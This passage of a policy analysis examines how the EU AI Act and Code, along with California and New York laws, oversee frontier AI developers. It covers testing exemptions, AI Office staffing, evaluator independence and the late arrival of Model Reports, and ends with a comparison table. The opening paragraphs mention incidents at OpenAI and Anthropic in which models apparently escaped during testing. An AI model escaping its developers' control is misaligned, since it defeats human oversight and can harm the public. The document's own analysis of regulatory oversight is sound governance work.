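*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies to a model its developer is still testing. The Act contains exemptions for research, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests. A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing phase, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. Punto Informatico, which quotes the official, expects this broad reading to lead to the first legal battles between the Commission and the companies.

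The Commission's interpretation would let it investigate an escape only after it had happened. Article 55 provides a stronger argument for acting earlier, because it requires developers to assess risks from a model's development as well as its use. According to Bloomberg, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If courts accept this, the AI Office could ask how a company had challenged its own test plans before running the test.

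The attempt could be slow and politically damaging. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and a formal case against two of the best-known AI developers could increase the tension. A long dispute over jurisdiction would also give a company grounds to withhold documents while the model became obsolete.

### Too few expert readers

The AI Office has about 140 staff, of whom 40 work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. The office has to supervise several developers, and each Model Report may run to hundreds of pages with supporting tests. METR's November assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, so the 40 safety staff could conduct about 16 such studies at once if they did nothing else.

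In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. This would cost money, and the AI Office would have to compete for experts with the companies it supervises.

The Commission can also appoint outside experts, and it has a scientific panel to advise it. In June 2026 the AI Office sought advice on how qualified and independent external evaluators should be (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026). Strict independence rules would reduce the number of eligible evaluators, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or hope to do so. But if the rules were loose, more reviewers would have reasons to avoid criticizing developers. The AI Office could accept an expert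 with a past connection to a developer, disclose that connection and have a colleague check the expert's work, as METR did with a member of its own team.

### Reports that arrive too late

The Code allows a company to send its Model Report on the day it releases a model. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days later. In the meantime, it must send an interim report with its reasons for proceeding. The AI Office could therefore receive the conclusion before the test results that support it.

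The AI Office receives the company's safety framework somewhat earlier, since a signatory must finalise it at least two weeks before releasing the model and share it within five business days of finalising it. The AI Office would then have about a week or more before the release to read the company's general rules, but not its argument about that particular model. California's rule has the same weakness, because a company can publish its report when it releases the model.

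If a company deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety argument, it must finish a new assessment before it releases the change. The updated report must include a dated log explaining how and why it has changed. For its most capable models, the company must generally update the report at least every six months. The AI Office could use these logs to follow a safety argument from one release to the next, but the logs begin with the first finished report and leave out earlier drafts.

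Continuous assessment, which GovAI recommends, would let an outsider read the argument while the company could still change it. A simpler legal rule could require the company to submit a draft several weeks before release, then list the changes made in the final version. Either rule might delay a product, and the reviewer would spend time on claims that the company later dropped. Early access could also make it less clear who is responsible, because a company might present a regulator's silence about a draft as approval. The law could reduce that risk by giving the regulator's silence no legal effect, but the public could still take it as approval.

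The table compares the main duties that apply by 1 January 2027.

| Source of the duty | What the developer must record or report | Who may see it | When | If the developer refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation and safety tests | AI Office | On request | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Without undue delay | The same |
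| EU Code: Model Report | Test results, reasons for release and how the company decided | AI Office, without most redactions; the public may get a summary | By release, or up to 15 business days later | The Commission can use its powers under the Act |
| EU Code: further records | Key decisions in the risk assessment | AI Office | On request | The same |
| California SB 53: public documents | Safety framework and a summary of risk assessments | The public, with redactions | Summary by release | Penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
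| California SB 53: internal use | Summary of risk assessments | Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months | The same |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework and incidents | The public for the framework; the state for incidents | Incidents within 72 hours | Penalty of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
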